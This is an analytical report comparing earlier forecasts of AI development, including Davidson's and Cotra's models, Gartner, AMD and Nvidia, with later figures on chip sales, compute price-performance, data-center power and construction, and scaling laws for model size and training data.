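| Year | Sold during the year (million H100-equivalents) | Sold since the start of 2022 (million) | Spending on the chips (2025 dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.3 | 0.3 | |
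| 2023 | 1.3 | 1.6 | $39 billion |
| 2024 | 5.3 | 6.9 | $120 billion |
| 2025 | About 13 | About 20 | $196 billion |

The first two rows include only Nvidia and Google, which slightly exaggerates the growth from 2023 to 2024.

The computing power sold per quarter grew about 6x in 2023 and has grown 2.5x a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. An earlier trend line through all quarters since 2022 gave 3.3x a year, which describes neither period well. Growth in the stock slows later than growth in sales because the stock includes chips from earlier years, and it still tripled in 2025.

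Not all of these chips were running. Data centers need time to install chips, and a chip maker may record a sale before the final owner receives them. About 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation at the end of 2025 if the delay was one quarter, or about 12 million if it was two.

There is no equally complete count for late 2026, but Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that computing capacity grew 2.6x in a year. If that rate holds for all of 2026, chip makers will have sold about 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year, and 30 to 40 million will be running. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped Google TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s, more than all the chips in the table's 2023 row.

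Epoch AI sees some evidence that growth is slowing further, but the evidence is not statistically significant and could reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, called Rubin. As of July 2026, Nvidia had not booked any Rubin sales.

### What forecasters expected

Davidson guessed that after wake-up the world's spending on computation would double about every three years, and that FLOP per dollar would at first double about as fast. Each would then grow 1.26x a year, so the computing power bought would grow 1.6x a year. At that rate, the computing power sold per quarter would have grown 3.6-fold between the end of 2022 and the third quarter of 2025. Quarterly sales of Nvidia's and Google's chips, measured in H100-equivalents, grew more than 30-fold over the same period.

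People who followed the chip business closely also expected too little. In August 2023 the market research company Gartner forecast that revenue from AI chips would rise from $53 billion that year to $119 billion in 2027. In June 2023 AMD, which competes with Nvidia, expected the market for AI chips in data centers to grow from $30 billion that year to more than $150 billion in 2027. By December it had raised these figures to $45 billion and more than $400 billion.

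| Forecast | Growth a year | Implied spending in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson, starting from the actual 2023 figure | 1.26x | $62 billion |
| Gartner, August 2023 | 1.2x | $79 billion |
| AMD, June 2023 | 1.5x | $67 billion |
| AMD, December 2023 | 1.7x | $134 billion |
| Outcome | 2.2x | $196 billion |

The 2025 figures assume steady growth between each forecast's two dates. Gartner also counted AI chips in phones and personal computers, so its total should have been higher than a count of data-center chips. Actual spending passed Gartner's 2027 forecast in 2024 or soon after.

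AMD had a reason to give high estimates. It announced both at events where it was presenting new chips, and it needed customers and investors to believe there was room for a second supplier. Its December forecast was still the most accurate of the four, although it too was well below the actual figure for 2025. By December, AMD had seen most of the 2023 surge in its competitor's accounts, so it had better information than Davidson or Gartner as well as a stronger motive to be optimistic. A seller's optimism is a poor guide in general, but lowering AMD's number to correct for self-interest would have made this forecast less accurate.

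Nvidia's reported revenue confirms the growth without relying on price estimates. Its data-center revenue was $15 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2023, $47.5 billion the next year and $115 billion the year after. *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (Xinhua, 2026) gives total revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter reported in November 2026, with about 93 percent of it, or $108 billion, from data centers. At that rate, Nvidia's annual data-center revenue would exceed the $400 billion that AMD expected for the whole market in 2027, although Nvidia's figure includes networking equipment.

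### Whether Davidson's figure measured something else

In his summary for Open Philanthropy, Davidson based the three-year doubling on the recent growth of semiconductor revenue, the time it takes to build a chip factory, and how fast countries expanded munitions production in wartime, rather than on sales of AI chips. All three are reasonable guides to how quickly a whole industry can grow when demand jumps.

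Sales of AI chips can grow much faster than total semiconductor sales. If AI chips made up a tenth of all chip sales, and their sales grew fivefold in two years while sales of other chips stayed the same, total sales would grow by only 40 percent over that period, which is slower than Davidson's rate. The figures for AI chips therefore don't refute a forecast about all semiconductors.

Higher prices also let spending grow without new factories. Epoch AI estimates that a B200 costs about $6,400 to produce, and buyers pay around $37,000. Most of that price goes to Nvidia's margin and research rather than manufacturing, so factory construction limits the number of chips far more than it limits Nvidia's revenue.

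But the FTM uses this number to work out how much computation AI developers can get, and for that purpose it was too low. Chips from a production line that used to make something else add to that computation just as chips from a new factory do. Davidson's estimate was sound for what it measured, but the input should have been the growth of spending on AI chips, which was 2.2x a year from 2023 to 2025. Even the slower pace since 2024, about 1.6x or 1.7x, is far above 1.26x.

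The gap should narrow as AI takes up more of the industry's capacity, because fewer other chips will be left to displace. Epoch AI doubts that capital spending on AI can keep growing so fast unless AI speeds up the economy. If that is right, Davidson's estimate could fit the early 2030s better than the years just after he made it.

### How fast computation became cheaper

Computing power has grown through both higher spending and better price-performance, which is the computing power that a dollar of hardware buys. Cotra expected the price of computation to halve every 2.5 years, so that a dollar would buy 32 percent more each year. The superforecasters' median answers for 2024 and 2050 imply that the price halves every 4.1 years, so that a dollar buys 18 percent more each year.

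Epoch AI measured the outcome by dividing the combined performance of the AI chips sold each quarter by what buyers paid for them, adjusted for inflation. From early 2023 to the end of 2025, a dollar bought about 49 percent more performance each year, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36 to 66 percent. At that rate, the price of a given amount of performance halves every 1.7 years. Both forecasts fall outside the interval, the tournament's by much more.

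Price-performance rose only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, while most of the money went to H100s. It then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Blackwell chips. In mid-2024, even the superforecasters' predictions would have looked too optimistic.

This pattern also makes the fitted rate look better than the total gain. Over the 11 quarters, the performance a dollar bought rose 2.5-fold, or 40 percent a year. Cotra's rate would have produced a 2.1-fold rise and the tournament's a 1.6-fold rise. Cotra's forecast was therefore less than a fifth too low, a small error compared with those for spending.

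Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell chip from 2025, delivers about 37 times as much performance per dollar as its P100 from 2016, which also works out at a gain of 49 percent a year. Some of that gain came from circuits built for neural networks, which the P100 lacked. Cotra had expected such specialisation to bring a one-off improvement. In May 2026, Epoch AI was still using a historical rate of about 30 percent a year, almost the same as Cotra's.

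### The effect of shorter numbers

A chip can do more operations per second on shorter numbers. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers and twice as many on 8-bit numbers. Shorter numbers are less exact, but neural networks tolerate a good deal of rounding. Epoch AI believes that the leading developers now widely use 8-bit formats in training.

A developer that switches from 16 to 8 bits can therefore get up to twice as many operations per dollar from the same chip. Epoch AI's 49 percent figure excludes this gain because Epoch AI multiplies each chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each number, so halving the bits and doubling the speed leaves the result unchanged. Epoch AI also finds that the speed of individual chips at a fixed 16 bits has risen 36 percent a year, with shorter formats adding to that.

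According to Hadshar, Cotra's forecast allowed for gains from further reductions in precision, while the question put to the tournament did not. For a developer that switched to 8 bits between 2023 and 2025, the doubling adds about 26 percent a year over three years, bringing the total improvement to almost 90 percent a year. By her own definition, Cotra may therefore have underestimated the recent gains by much more than the comparison above suggests. But developers can't repeat such gains many times, because after they go from 8 bits to 4 there is little precision left to cut.

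For the newest chips, price-performance depends heavily on the number format. The GB300 is no faster than the older GB200 on 8-bit numbers and costs about 16 percent more, so it is worse value in that format. It is 50 percent faster on 4-bit numbers, so its performance per dollar is about a third higher by Epoch AI's measure. Counting the GB300 at its 8-bit speed lowers the growth in price-performance from 49 to about 40 percent a year and the total gain from 2.5-fold to 2.1-fold, which is the gain Cotra's rate would have produced.

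Peak speed is also an imperfect measure of useful work, since chips differ in memory and in how fast they exchange data. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6x in a year when peak 8-bit computing power grew 2.6x. None of the forecasts distinguished between these two measures.

### Buying chips and renting them

Price-performance here is based on a chip's purchase price. Cotra's model uses the number of operations a developer gets per dollar spent on training, and calculating that requires assumptions about how long the chip lasts, how heavily it is used and who owns it.

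| Forecast or case | FLOP per dollar |
|---|---|
| Cotra's 2020 forecast for 2025 | 4 × 10^17 |
| Superforecasters' median for 2024 | 7 × 10^17 |
| Cotra's 2022 correction, for 2025 | 3.8 × 10^18 |
| H100 rented at $2 an hour, 40% of full speed | 7 × 10^17 |
| Grok 4, estimated compute divided by estimated cost | 1 × 10^18 |
| H100 bought for $26,000, four years at 40% of full speed | 1.9 × 10^18 |
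| B200 bought for $37,000, four years at 40% of full speed | 3.4 × 10^18 |
| H100 bought for $26,000, four years at full speed | 4.9 × 10^18 |

The figures in the single-chip rows are for 16-bit numbers and would double for 8-bit numbers. A chip's $26,000 price, spread over four years, comes to about 74 cents an hour. A renter pays nearly three times as much because the rent also covers the server, network, building, electricity and owner's profit.

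Cotra's first forecast was too low in every case. Her corrected forecast is close to what a company gets per dollar from the latest chips, counting only the purchase price, but almost four times too high for Grok 4, the best-documented large training run of 2025. She had good reasons for the correction, but in August 2022 she could not foresee the chip shortage after ChatGPT, which let Nvidia charge several times its production cost.

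Hadshar, however, concluded from an Epoch AI estimate in July 2023 that both Cotra's corrected figure and the tournament's were already too low. The last row of the table shows how this is possible. At full speed and at the purchase price, a dollar spent on an H100 buys more computation than Cotra expected and about seven times the superforecasters' figure. The tournament asked about retail prices, so the purchase price is the fairer test of its forecasts, and by that test the superforecasters did badly. Hadshar found that some had relied on outdated data and unknowingly predicted that computation would cost more in the future than it already did.

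Purchase and rental prices can also move in opposite directions. Epoch AI estimates that the price of an H100 fell from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025. In the first months of 2026, the hourly price of renting a chip rose by about 30 percent as OpenAI and Anthropic competed for scarce capacity. A developer renting the same chips got almost a quarter less computation per dollar, even though new chips were better value than ever. Neither Cotra's smooth curve nor Davidson's model, in which research steadily makes hardware cheaper, allows for such a reversal.

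Both models also use a single price for all developers. In early 2025, a dollar that Google spent on its TPU v6e bought about 18 times as much performance as a dollar that a Chinese company spent on the H20, a chip that Nvidia weakened to comply with US export controls. This is partly because Google pays close to the cost of production, while the Chinese company also pays Nvidia's margin. At Cotra's rate of improvement, hardware would take more than ten years to become 18 times cheaper.

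## Electricity and data-center power

A developer can use a chip only once somebody can power and cool it. Neither of the two main models has a separate term for this. Bio Anchors includes electricity in the price of computation, because Cotra started from the price of renting a chip, which covers the owner's electricity bill. In the FTM, a developer can use as much computation as it can buy from the world's supply of chips. Davidson's summary for Open Philanthropy does not list power among the model's limitations. He considered how long it takes to build a chip factory, but the model does not include the time it takes to build power stations or grid connections.

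Electricity prices have little effect on the cost of training AI models. Cottier and colleagues estimate that energy makes up 2 to 6 percent of training costs, so doubling its price would raise the total by only 2 to 6 percent. A power shortage that more spending couldn't quickly fix would matter more.

Grok 4's training took 310 gigawatt-hours. On Cotra's path, the largest run of 2040 uses 10,000 times as much computation. By a rough calculation, that would take 3,100 terawatt-hours (TWh) at Grok 4's efficiency, or roughly a tenth of the world's yearly consumption. But Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates that chips' energy efficiency improves by about 40 percent a year. Fifteen years of that would cut the figure to 20 TWh, or 4.5 gigawatts (GW) for six months, about twice the planned capacity of the largest site now under construction. The omission therefore matters little over two decades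 if chips keep improving. It could matter more over two or three years, when developers may want power faster than anyone can connect it.

### Energy forecasts made before 2024

Forecasters in 2022 had good reason to distrust alarming predictions of electricity use. According to Lovins (2025), the US coal industry claimed in 1999 that information technology would need half of the country's electricity by 2020. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), a study from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, estimates that data centers used 4.7 percent in 2024. In 2010, forecasters predicted that data centers worldwide would use 70 percent more electricity by 2018. Their consumption rose 6 percent, while their computing capacity rose 550 percent.

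Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2022), in *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink*, cited that miss. The group, most of whom worked at Google, predicted that the total carbon footprint of training would level off and then fall before 2030 if the whole field adopted best practices. They calculated emissions as

tonnes of CO2 = hours × processors × average power × PUE × carbon intensity

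with power in megawatts. PUE, or power usage effectiveness, is a facility's total energy use divided by that of its computing equipment, so it measures the overhead for cooling and power distribution. Patterson and colleagues estimated that better model designs could cut computation by a factor of 5 to 10, specialised chips could cut energy by 2 to 5, and efficient data centers by another 1.4 to 2. Choosing places with clean electricity could cut carbon by a further factor of 5 to 10. For a 2017 translation model, all of this together reduced energy 83-fold and carbon 747-fold by 2021, with no loss of quality.

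They also found that machine learning took 10 to 15 percent of Google's energy in sample weeks in 2019, 2020 and 2021, and concluded that machine learning's energy consumption was not skyrocketing. But Google's total consumption rose from 15.4 TWh in 2020 to 18.3 TWh in 2021, so with a stable share, machine learning's consumption probably rose by nearly a fifth.

Quality stays fixed in the translation example, but developers used the savings to train better models. GPT-3 took 1,287 megawatt-hours to train, and Grok 4 took 240 times as much five years later. The energy used by the largest training runs grew 3x a year, even though each unit of energy powered nearly seven times as much computation by the end. To keep emissions per run level, the electricity would have had to become 240 times cleaner. Electricity at the Oklahoma site where Google trained one of its models was five times cleaner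 than the US average, but a developer can make that switch only once.

Early evidence fit the forecast better. *Counting Carbon* (2023) looked at 95 models from nine years and found no consistent rise in emissions within individual tasks. Emissions from translation models had peaked in 2019. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) found that the impacts of training were growing despite efforts to reduce carbon. It adds that replacing hardware often saves electricity but shifts some of the damage to manufacturing, which Patterson and colleagues had left out. Their forecast runs to 2030 and depends on a condition that the field has never fully met, so nobody can strictly refute it. But its reasoning has held up badly, because it relied on efficiency improving faster than the demand for computation grew.

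*The growing energy footprint of artificial intelligence* (de Vries, October 2023) instead projected electricity use from server sales. Nvidia was on course to deliver 100,000 AI servers that year. Running constantly at full power, at 6.5 to 10.2 kW each, they would use 5.7 to 8.9 TWh a year. By 2027, Nvidia might ship 1.5 million servers a year, which would need 9.75 to 15.3 GW, or 85 to 134 TWh a year. The calculation leaves out cooling and all servers shipped before 2027. It also assumes that the servers never idle, which de Vries said would overstate their electricity use.

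US electricity demand had grown less than 1 percent a year for two decades, as Anthropic noted in a 2025 policy paper. Utilities had little reason, from their own records, to expect faster growth. A planner who extended that trend in 2022 would have ordered very little new equipment.

### What data centers use now

| Source | What the figure covers | Electricity a year |
|---|---|---|
| de Vries, forecast | Nvidia AI servers shipped in 2027, without cooling | 85–134 TWh |
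| IEA, estimate | All data centers, 2025 | 485 TWh |
| IEA, projection | All data centers, 2030 | 950 TWh |
| Smith and colleagues, estimate | US data centers, 2024 | 192 TWh |
| Smith and colleagues, projection | US data centers, 2026 | About 300 TWh |
| Smith and colleagues, projection | US data centers, 2030 | 649 TWh (521–843) |

The International Energy Agency estimates in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that data centers worldwide used 17 percent more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, and that AI-focused ones used 50 percent more. The 50 percent figure looks low compared with chip sales. The total computing power of all AI chips sold to date tripled in 2025, and even with more efficient chips, the electrical power needed to run them should have about doubled. Owners had not yet installed many of the chips sold late in the year, and AI also runs in data centers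 that the agency may not class as AI-focused, which could explain the gap.

Most of these figures are estimates from models rather than meter readings. Smith and colleagues multiply the number of installed servers by their average power and then by PUE. Their 2024 figure fell at the low end of what the same laboratory had estimated in 2024, because newer data showed fewer chip shipments and because experts said that servers answering users' requests were much less busy than assumed. For a server that is busy a fraction *u* of the time, they calculate

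average power = operating power × u + idle power × (1 − u)

The projection for 2030 is based on the assumptions that idle AI servers draw 20 percent of their rated power and that, by then, those serving users are busy 20 percent of the time. Even if a busy server draws its full rated power, average draw for servers serving users is then only 36 percent of that rating. Raising both assumptions to 30 percent adds 133 TWh to the projection, a fifth of the total.

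De Vries's server forecast looks accurate when converted to chips. At eight chips each, 1.5 million servers contain 12 million chips. Smith and colleagues count about 7 million AI chips shipped in 2024 and expect 19 million in 2030, which implies 11 to 12 million in 2027 if growth is steady. The two counts differ in scope, since theirs is meant to cover the US and includes other makers' chips. But each chip, with its share of the server, now needs about 1.9 kilowatts, more than the 0.8 to 1.3 de Vries assumed.

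The figure of 134 TWh is too low if read as AI's total electricity consumption in 2027. Epoch AI estimates that all AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 GW at full load, including cooling. If 60 to 80 percent of them were running, at an average of 50 to 80 percent of full load, they were using roughly 80 to 170 TWh a year. AI had therefore reached the forecast range about two years early.

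The same paper overestimated the energy needed per request. It calculated that answering every Google search with an AI like ChatGPT would take 23 to 29 TWh a year on the hardware of the time. The IEA now puts the figure for all conventional internet searches below 4 TWh. But generating video or running an agent can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer, and people increasingly use AI for such work. De Vries had warned that greater efficiency might increase total energy use in this way.

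The two projections for 2030 are hard to reconcile. If data centers use 649 TWh in the US and 950 TWh worldwide, consumption outside the US can grow by only about a fifth in five years. In early 2025 the IEA had expected about 430 TWh for the US. Smith and colleagues attribute the difference to assumptions about chip shipments. They also don't model limits on grid power, while the IEA thinks bottlenecks have made the fastest near-term growth less likely.

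### From chips to megawatts

To convert a number of chips into a data center's power, forecasters must add the power for servers, networking, cooling and electrical losses to that of the chips themselves. Nvidia rates the GPU in its GB200 system at about 1.2 kilowatts. At Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's data center in Memphis, the first 110,000 GB200s account for 210 megawatts, according to SpaceX's stock market filing, quoted on Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* page. That is 1.9 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the server's power. Epoch AI's estimate for all computing equipment, including networking, is 14 percent higher. To account for cooling and power losses, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* multiplies the equipment's power by 1.2 at sites run by companies such as Google and Amazon, and by 1.4 elsewhere.

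| What the figure includes | Per chip | 1.11 million H100-equivalents (445,000 chips) | 1.5 million H100-equivalents (600,000 chips) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | 1.2 kW | 0.53 GW | 0.72 GW |
| Plus rest of the server | 1.9 kW | 0.85 GW | 1.1 GW |
| Plus networking and other computing equipment (IT power) | 2.2 kW | 0.96 GW | 1.3 GW |
| Plus cooling and power losses | 3.0 kW | 1.3 GW | 1.8 GW |

The total is 2.5 times the power of the chips alone, which is the multiplier Epoch AI uses for the whole world's stock.

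The table has two columns for Colossus 2 because Epoch AI has published two sizes for it. Its dashboard lists 1.5 million H100-equivalents, while its detailed page on the site lists 1.11 million and 946 megawatts of IT power. The smaller number is better supported. Satellite images from June 2026 showed enough cooling for about 850 megawatts and enough turbines for about 900, while 1.5 million H100-equivalents would need 1,300 megawatts. The November ranking still lists the site at 946 megawatts. Epoch AI expects 1.82 million H100-equivalents in February 2027, so the dashboard's number may be an early projection. With 1.11 million, a training run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP using the whole site would take about eleven weeks, compared with eight weeks with 1.5 million.

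According to Epoch AI, data centers run at 60 to 80 percent of capacity on average. At that rate, Colossus 2 would use 7 to 9 TWh a year. De Vries expected all the AI servers Nvidia would deliver in 2023 to use about the same amount.

Amazon's New Carlisle site, which Anthropic uses, is slightly larger by power, at 1,037 megawatts, but has only 818,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*. The record for electrical power at one site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and the record for computing power has doubled every seven, Epoch AI found. The difference implies that each megawatt supports about 43 percent more computation every year, close to the measured gain in chip efficiency.

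### How long a site takes to build

Epoch AI finds that a developer can build a gigawatt site in about 2.1 years. It dates construction from the first visible land clearing to the first evidence that the whole facility has 1 GW. The dates come from satellite images, permits and company statements, and are approximate because images and filings arrive irregularly. The estimate excludes finding land and negotiating for power, which can take a long time.

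If training compute grows 5x a year, it grows 29-fold in the time it takes to build such a site. Better chips and longer training runs supply part of that increase, so power use grows more slowly than compute. Epoch AI found that, as of 2025, the power used to train the leading models was doubling every year. At that rate, a developer starting construction has to plan for a training run that needs about four times as much power as today's.

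SpaceXAI built faster than average. Its contractors began clearing land next to an existing building in February 2025, the first 110,000 chips were running by October, and the site passed 1 GW within sixteen months. To get power quickly, the company installed gas turbines just across the state line in Mississippi, possibly to get faster approval.

Other developers are trying on-site generation because the grid is slow. The think tank IFP cites ten-year delays in permitting new transmission lines and connecting power plants. Generating electricity on site is expensive because, according to the IEA, the owner needs 30 to 70 percent more gas capacity than the data center's demand to keep the supply reliable. But Colossus 2 cost about $36 billion. If it lasts five years, each idle month wastes about $600 million, so its owner can afford to pay far more than the usual price for electricity.

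Orders for gas turbines rose 70 percent in 2025, and the IEA doubts that on-site gas will always be faster than waiting for a grid connection. Satellite images show that developers have started clearing land or building at only about a fifth of the proposed US projects. The IEA expects on-site gas to supply 15 to 27 GW to data centers by 2030.

### Has power slowed AI down?

At OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, the grid operator could supply only eight buildings until new transmission lines were ready, though Oracle's Larry Ellison had spoken of up to 20. The Information also reported that transformers were so hard to get that OpenAI had almost considered assembling its own. The companies expected the site to reach 1.2 GW by mid-2026. According to Epoch AI's log, it reached 824 MW of IT power on 1 November, or about 1.15 GW with cooling, roughly four months late. The transformer shortage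 may have caused the delay, but so could problems with chips or construction.

The delay may matter less for GPT-6 Astra than for its successor. From December 2025 to at least late March 2026, Abilene held the equivalent of 250,000 H100s, or about 100,000 Blackwell chips. OpenAI said it used more than 100,000 GPUs in Texas for Astra, so the training run probably used nearly the whole site. A bigger site would have allowed a bigger run, but even on the original schedule, the full 1.2 GW would have arrived late for a model released in September. Abilene now has about 400,000 chips, the number Nvidia's chief executive promised for OpenAI's next models.

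*Power Is the First AI Policy*, from NYU's research institute DRI, reports that nearly half of the 12 GW of US data-center capacity planned for 2026 faced delays or cancellation, that the wait for a transformer had grown from 24–30 months to four or five years, and that the utility AEP Ohio had stopped connecting new data centers. These figures show that the grid is under strain, but plans are a poor baseline for measuring lost growth because developers announce more projects than they finish. Despite these problems, US spending on data-center construction was nearly four times as high as a year earlier.

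A slowdown caused by power shortages is hard to see in the totals. The size of the largest data-center site kept growing through 2026, and so did chip sales. Sales growth has slowed since 2023, but that year's surge was unlikely to last even with ample power. A growing stock of chips waiting for power would be better evidence of a shortage. The estimates of how many chips were running at the end of 2025 can't be used to detect such a stock, because they assume that chips start running one or two quarters after they are sold.

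Some analysts think the United States has enough electricity but lacks ways to deliver it. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can’t plug in* (2026) makes this case, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *America May Not Need a Massive Energy Build-Out* cites a Duke University study that found room for large new loads on the existing grid. Utilities build for the few hours of highest demand, so much of their capacity is idle the rest of the time. The IEA suggests faster connections for data centers that agree to cut their consumption when the grid is busy. If many owners agree, connection queues could shrink well before anyone builds new power lines.

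The FTM already forecast too little growth in training compute, so adding a power limit would have made its forecasts up to 2026 less accurate. Leaving out that limit could matter more in the years ahead. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* calculated in late 2025 that the largest training run could use 2.5 million H100-equivalents within two years if the trend continued. The largest sites due by late 2027 would have 2 to 2.3 million, and Meta plans one with 3.7 million for January 2028. Developers could therefore stay close to the trend until early 2028, provided that these sites open on time and a single run can use a whole site.

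After that, the plans look less adequate. The largest planned site by power, Microsoft's in Wisconsin, should reach 2.26 GW in the second quarter of 2028, so the record would have taken about 16 months to double instead of ten. A site built at the average speed would have to be under construction already to beat it by then, though a developer as fast as SpaceXAI could still start one in time. Local opposition could slow growth further. The IEA reports that communities are increasingly resisting data centers over electricity prices and the environment, and blocking a project today would mostly reduce the capacity added in 2028 or later.

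Developers can also spread one training run over several sites. Epoch AI has sketched a 10 GW run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart, though it expects developers to build multi-gigawatt sites first. Davidson's fastest transitions, in which one run quickly comes to use a large share of the world's chips, depend on something like this multi-site training. Colossus 2 has only about 3 percent of the computing power likely to be running worldwide at the end of 2026. No single site has the electricity for much more, so a developer that wanted to use a tenth of the world's chips for one run would have to connect several of the largest data centers.

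## Model size, training data and sparse models

A developer with a fixed amount of computing power can train a large model on a little text or a smaller model on more. Around 2020, people often measured progress by a model's parameter count, the number of adjustable values inside it, and several forecasters expected this count to keep climbing. Among models whose size is public, the count has grown little since 2021, although the computation used in the largest training runs has grown several hundredfold.

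Language models read text in tokens, which average about three-quarters of an English word. For each token, every parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition. During training, the computer also works out how to adjust each parameter, which takes about twice as many operations again. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens therefore takes

training FLOP ≈ 6 × N × D

OpenAI trained GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. The formula gives 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP, in line with the figure OpenAI published.

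### Why forecasters expected larger models

The formula gives the computation needed to train a model of any size on any amount of data, but not which combination works best. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues tested this at OpenAI on models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. They measured each model's loss, which is its average error in predicting the next token. They found that loss is lowest when the number of parameters grows as the 0.73 power of computation and the amount of data as the 0.27 power. By this result, a developer with ten times as much computation should make the model 5.4 times as large and train it on only 1.9 times as much text.

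Developers took the advice. By late 2021, Microsoft and Nvidia had built Megatron-Turing NLG, with 530 billion parameters, three times as many as GPT-3. They trained it on slightly less text than GPT-3.

Cotra expected large models for another reason. Under her neural network anchors, transformative AI requires a model with about 3 × 10^14 parameters, 1,700 times as many as GPT-3 has. She didn't predict when anyone would build one.

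At its April 2021 conference, NVIDIA (2021) showed a chart of language models growing from 94 million parameters in 2018 to GPT-3's 175 billion in 2020, and predicted models with 100 trillion by 2023. AnandTech's *The NVIDIA GTC 2021 Keynote Live Blog* (2021) also quotes a prediction of "multi-trillion parameter models by next year".

The forecast of 100 trillion parameters was implausible even under the scaling laws of the time. By Kaplan and colleagues' rule, a developer would train a model of that size on about 3 trillion tokens, which would take 1.9 × 10^27 FLOP. That is 90 times the estimated training compute of GPT-4, the largest model of early 2023. Nvidia may have had sparse models in mind, which need much less computation for their size. The shorter-range forecast came true only for sparse models. Alibaba researchers described one with 10 trillion parameters in October 2021.

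A more careful analysis from Epoch AI, *Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022), collected the sizes of 238 notable models. A single trend line showed size growing 0.9 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year after 2018, about the rate that Nvidia's forecast implied. But the models fell into two groups, with few between 20 billion and 70 billion parameters. Size grew 0.5 OOMs a year among models below this gap and did not grow among those above it.

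Extending the single trend line would have given a very bad forecast. The largest model in the dataset had about 2 trillion parameters, and four more years at 0.9 OOMs a year would have taken the record to 8,000 trillion. The flat line for the largest models was a much better guide. Villalobos and colleagues also correctly expected the gap to close within a couple of years. In 2023, other developers released Falcon-40B and Yi-34B, whose names give their sizes in billions of parameters.

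They also warned that memory might limit the size of models. Training an ordinary model with more than 10 trillion parameters would probably require larger supercomputers, links between them or slower types of memory. Computation and data became obstacles before memory did, and nobody is known to have tried to train an ordinary model that large, so this prediction remains untested.

### The Chinchilla result

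In March 2022, DeepMind's *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) overturned the advice to spend most new computation on model size. The researchers trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. In one of their three analyses, they fixed nine compute budgets and trained models of different sizes within each. Each budget had a best size, because smaller models had too few parameters to use the data well and larger ones were trained on too little data. The best size grew as the 0.49 power of compute, and the other two analyses gave exponents of 0.50 and 0.46.

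Size and data should therefore grow about equally. The rule of thumb is 20 tokens per parameter, and GPT-3 had fewer than two.

As a direct test, DeepMind trained Chinchilla with the same amount of compute as Gopher, its earlier 280-billion-parameter model, but made it a quarter of the size and used more than four times the data. Chinchilla correctly answered 67.6 percent of the questions in MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, compared with 60 percent for Gopher and 43.9 percent for GPT-3. It also beat the 530-billion-parameter Megatron-Turing NLG on nearly every task in the comparison.

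Hoffmann and colleagues thought earlier researchers had gone wrong partly by using the same training schedule for every model. The schedule sets how quickly the adjustments to the parameters shrink, and one that is too long for the amount of data makes a model perform worse than it could. Short training runs on little data therefore gave misleadingly poor results, which led the earlier researchers to underestimate the value of more data. Their experiments had also used mostly very small models. Later researchers have disputed how much the schedule mattered, but they confirmed that the new ratio of training data to model size works better.

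The third analysis fitted a formula for the loss:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the error that would remain with unlimited size and data. The second term is the penalty for too few parameters, and the third is for too little data. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate this analysis, found that the published fit did not match the data. The stated uncertainty was so small that justifying it would have taken more than 600,000 experiments, and DeepMind probably ran fewer than 500. With a corrected fit, both exponents are about 0.35 and the result agrees with the other two analyses.

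With equal exponents, the two penalties are equal at the best balance. A model with *k* times the best size and *m* times the best amount of data then reaches the same loss if

k^(−0.35) + m^(−0.35) = 2

A rough calculation from this rule and the ratio of 20 suggests that a developer who had not followed the old advice could have reached GPT-3's loss with about 60 percent of the computation, Gopher's with half and Megatron-Turing NLG's with a third. The saving was worthwhile but small compared with the growth in budgets over the next few years.

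### Why developers train small models for longer

Training on twenty tokens per parameter minimises the loss for a given training budget, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the ratio is optimal only for that purpose. A company also has to run the model for its users, which takes about 2N operations for each token the model processes or generates. If the model handles T tokens over its life, training and running it take about 6ND + 2NT operations in total, of which only 6ND counts as training compute.

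By the rule above, a 35-billion-parameter model can reach the same loss as a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens if it is trained on 2.5 times as much data. Training the smaller model takes 25 percent more computation, but running it takes half as much per token. The smaller model therefore uses less computation overall once it has processed about 2.1 trillion tokens for users, or 1.5 times the larger model's training data.

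A popular product passes that point easily. OpenAI spent $1.8 billion on running its models in 2024, more than three times the cost of its final training runs over a similar period. Training a model with a higher ratio of data to parameters than the one that minimizes training cost is called overtraining, though it doesn't make the model worse.

A model a quarter of the best size needs 16 times the data and four times the computation. If a model is less than about a seventh of the best size, no amount of data can make up for its small size.

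Meta's technical report on Llama 3.1 describes both a model close to the best size for its training computation and a much smaller, overtrained one. The largest model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens, or 39 per parameter. Meta's own experiments put the best size for this amount of computation at 402 billion parameters, even though the ratio is nearly double the rule of 20 tokens per parameter. The best ratio depends on the data and the training method, so a ratio of 39 doesn't prove that a company was trying to save on running costs. The smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, is clearly overtrained. Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, or 1,900 per parameter. If the loss formula holds that far, a 34-billion-parameter model could have matched it with a fifth of the training computation.

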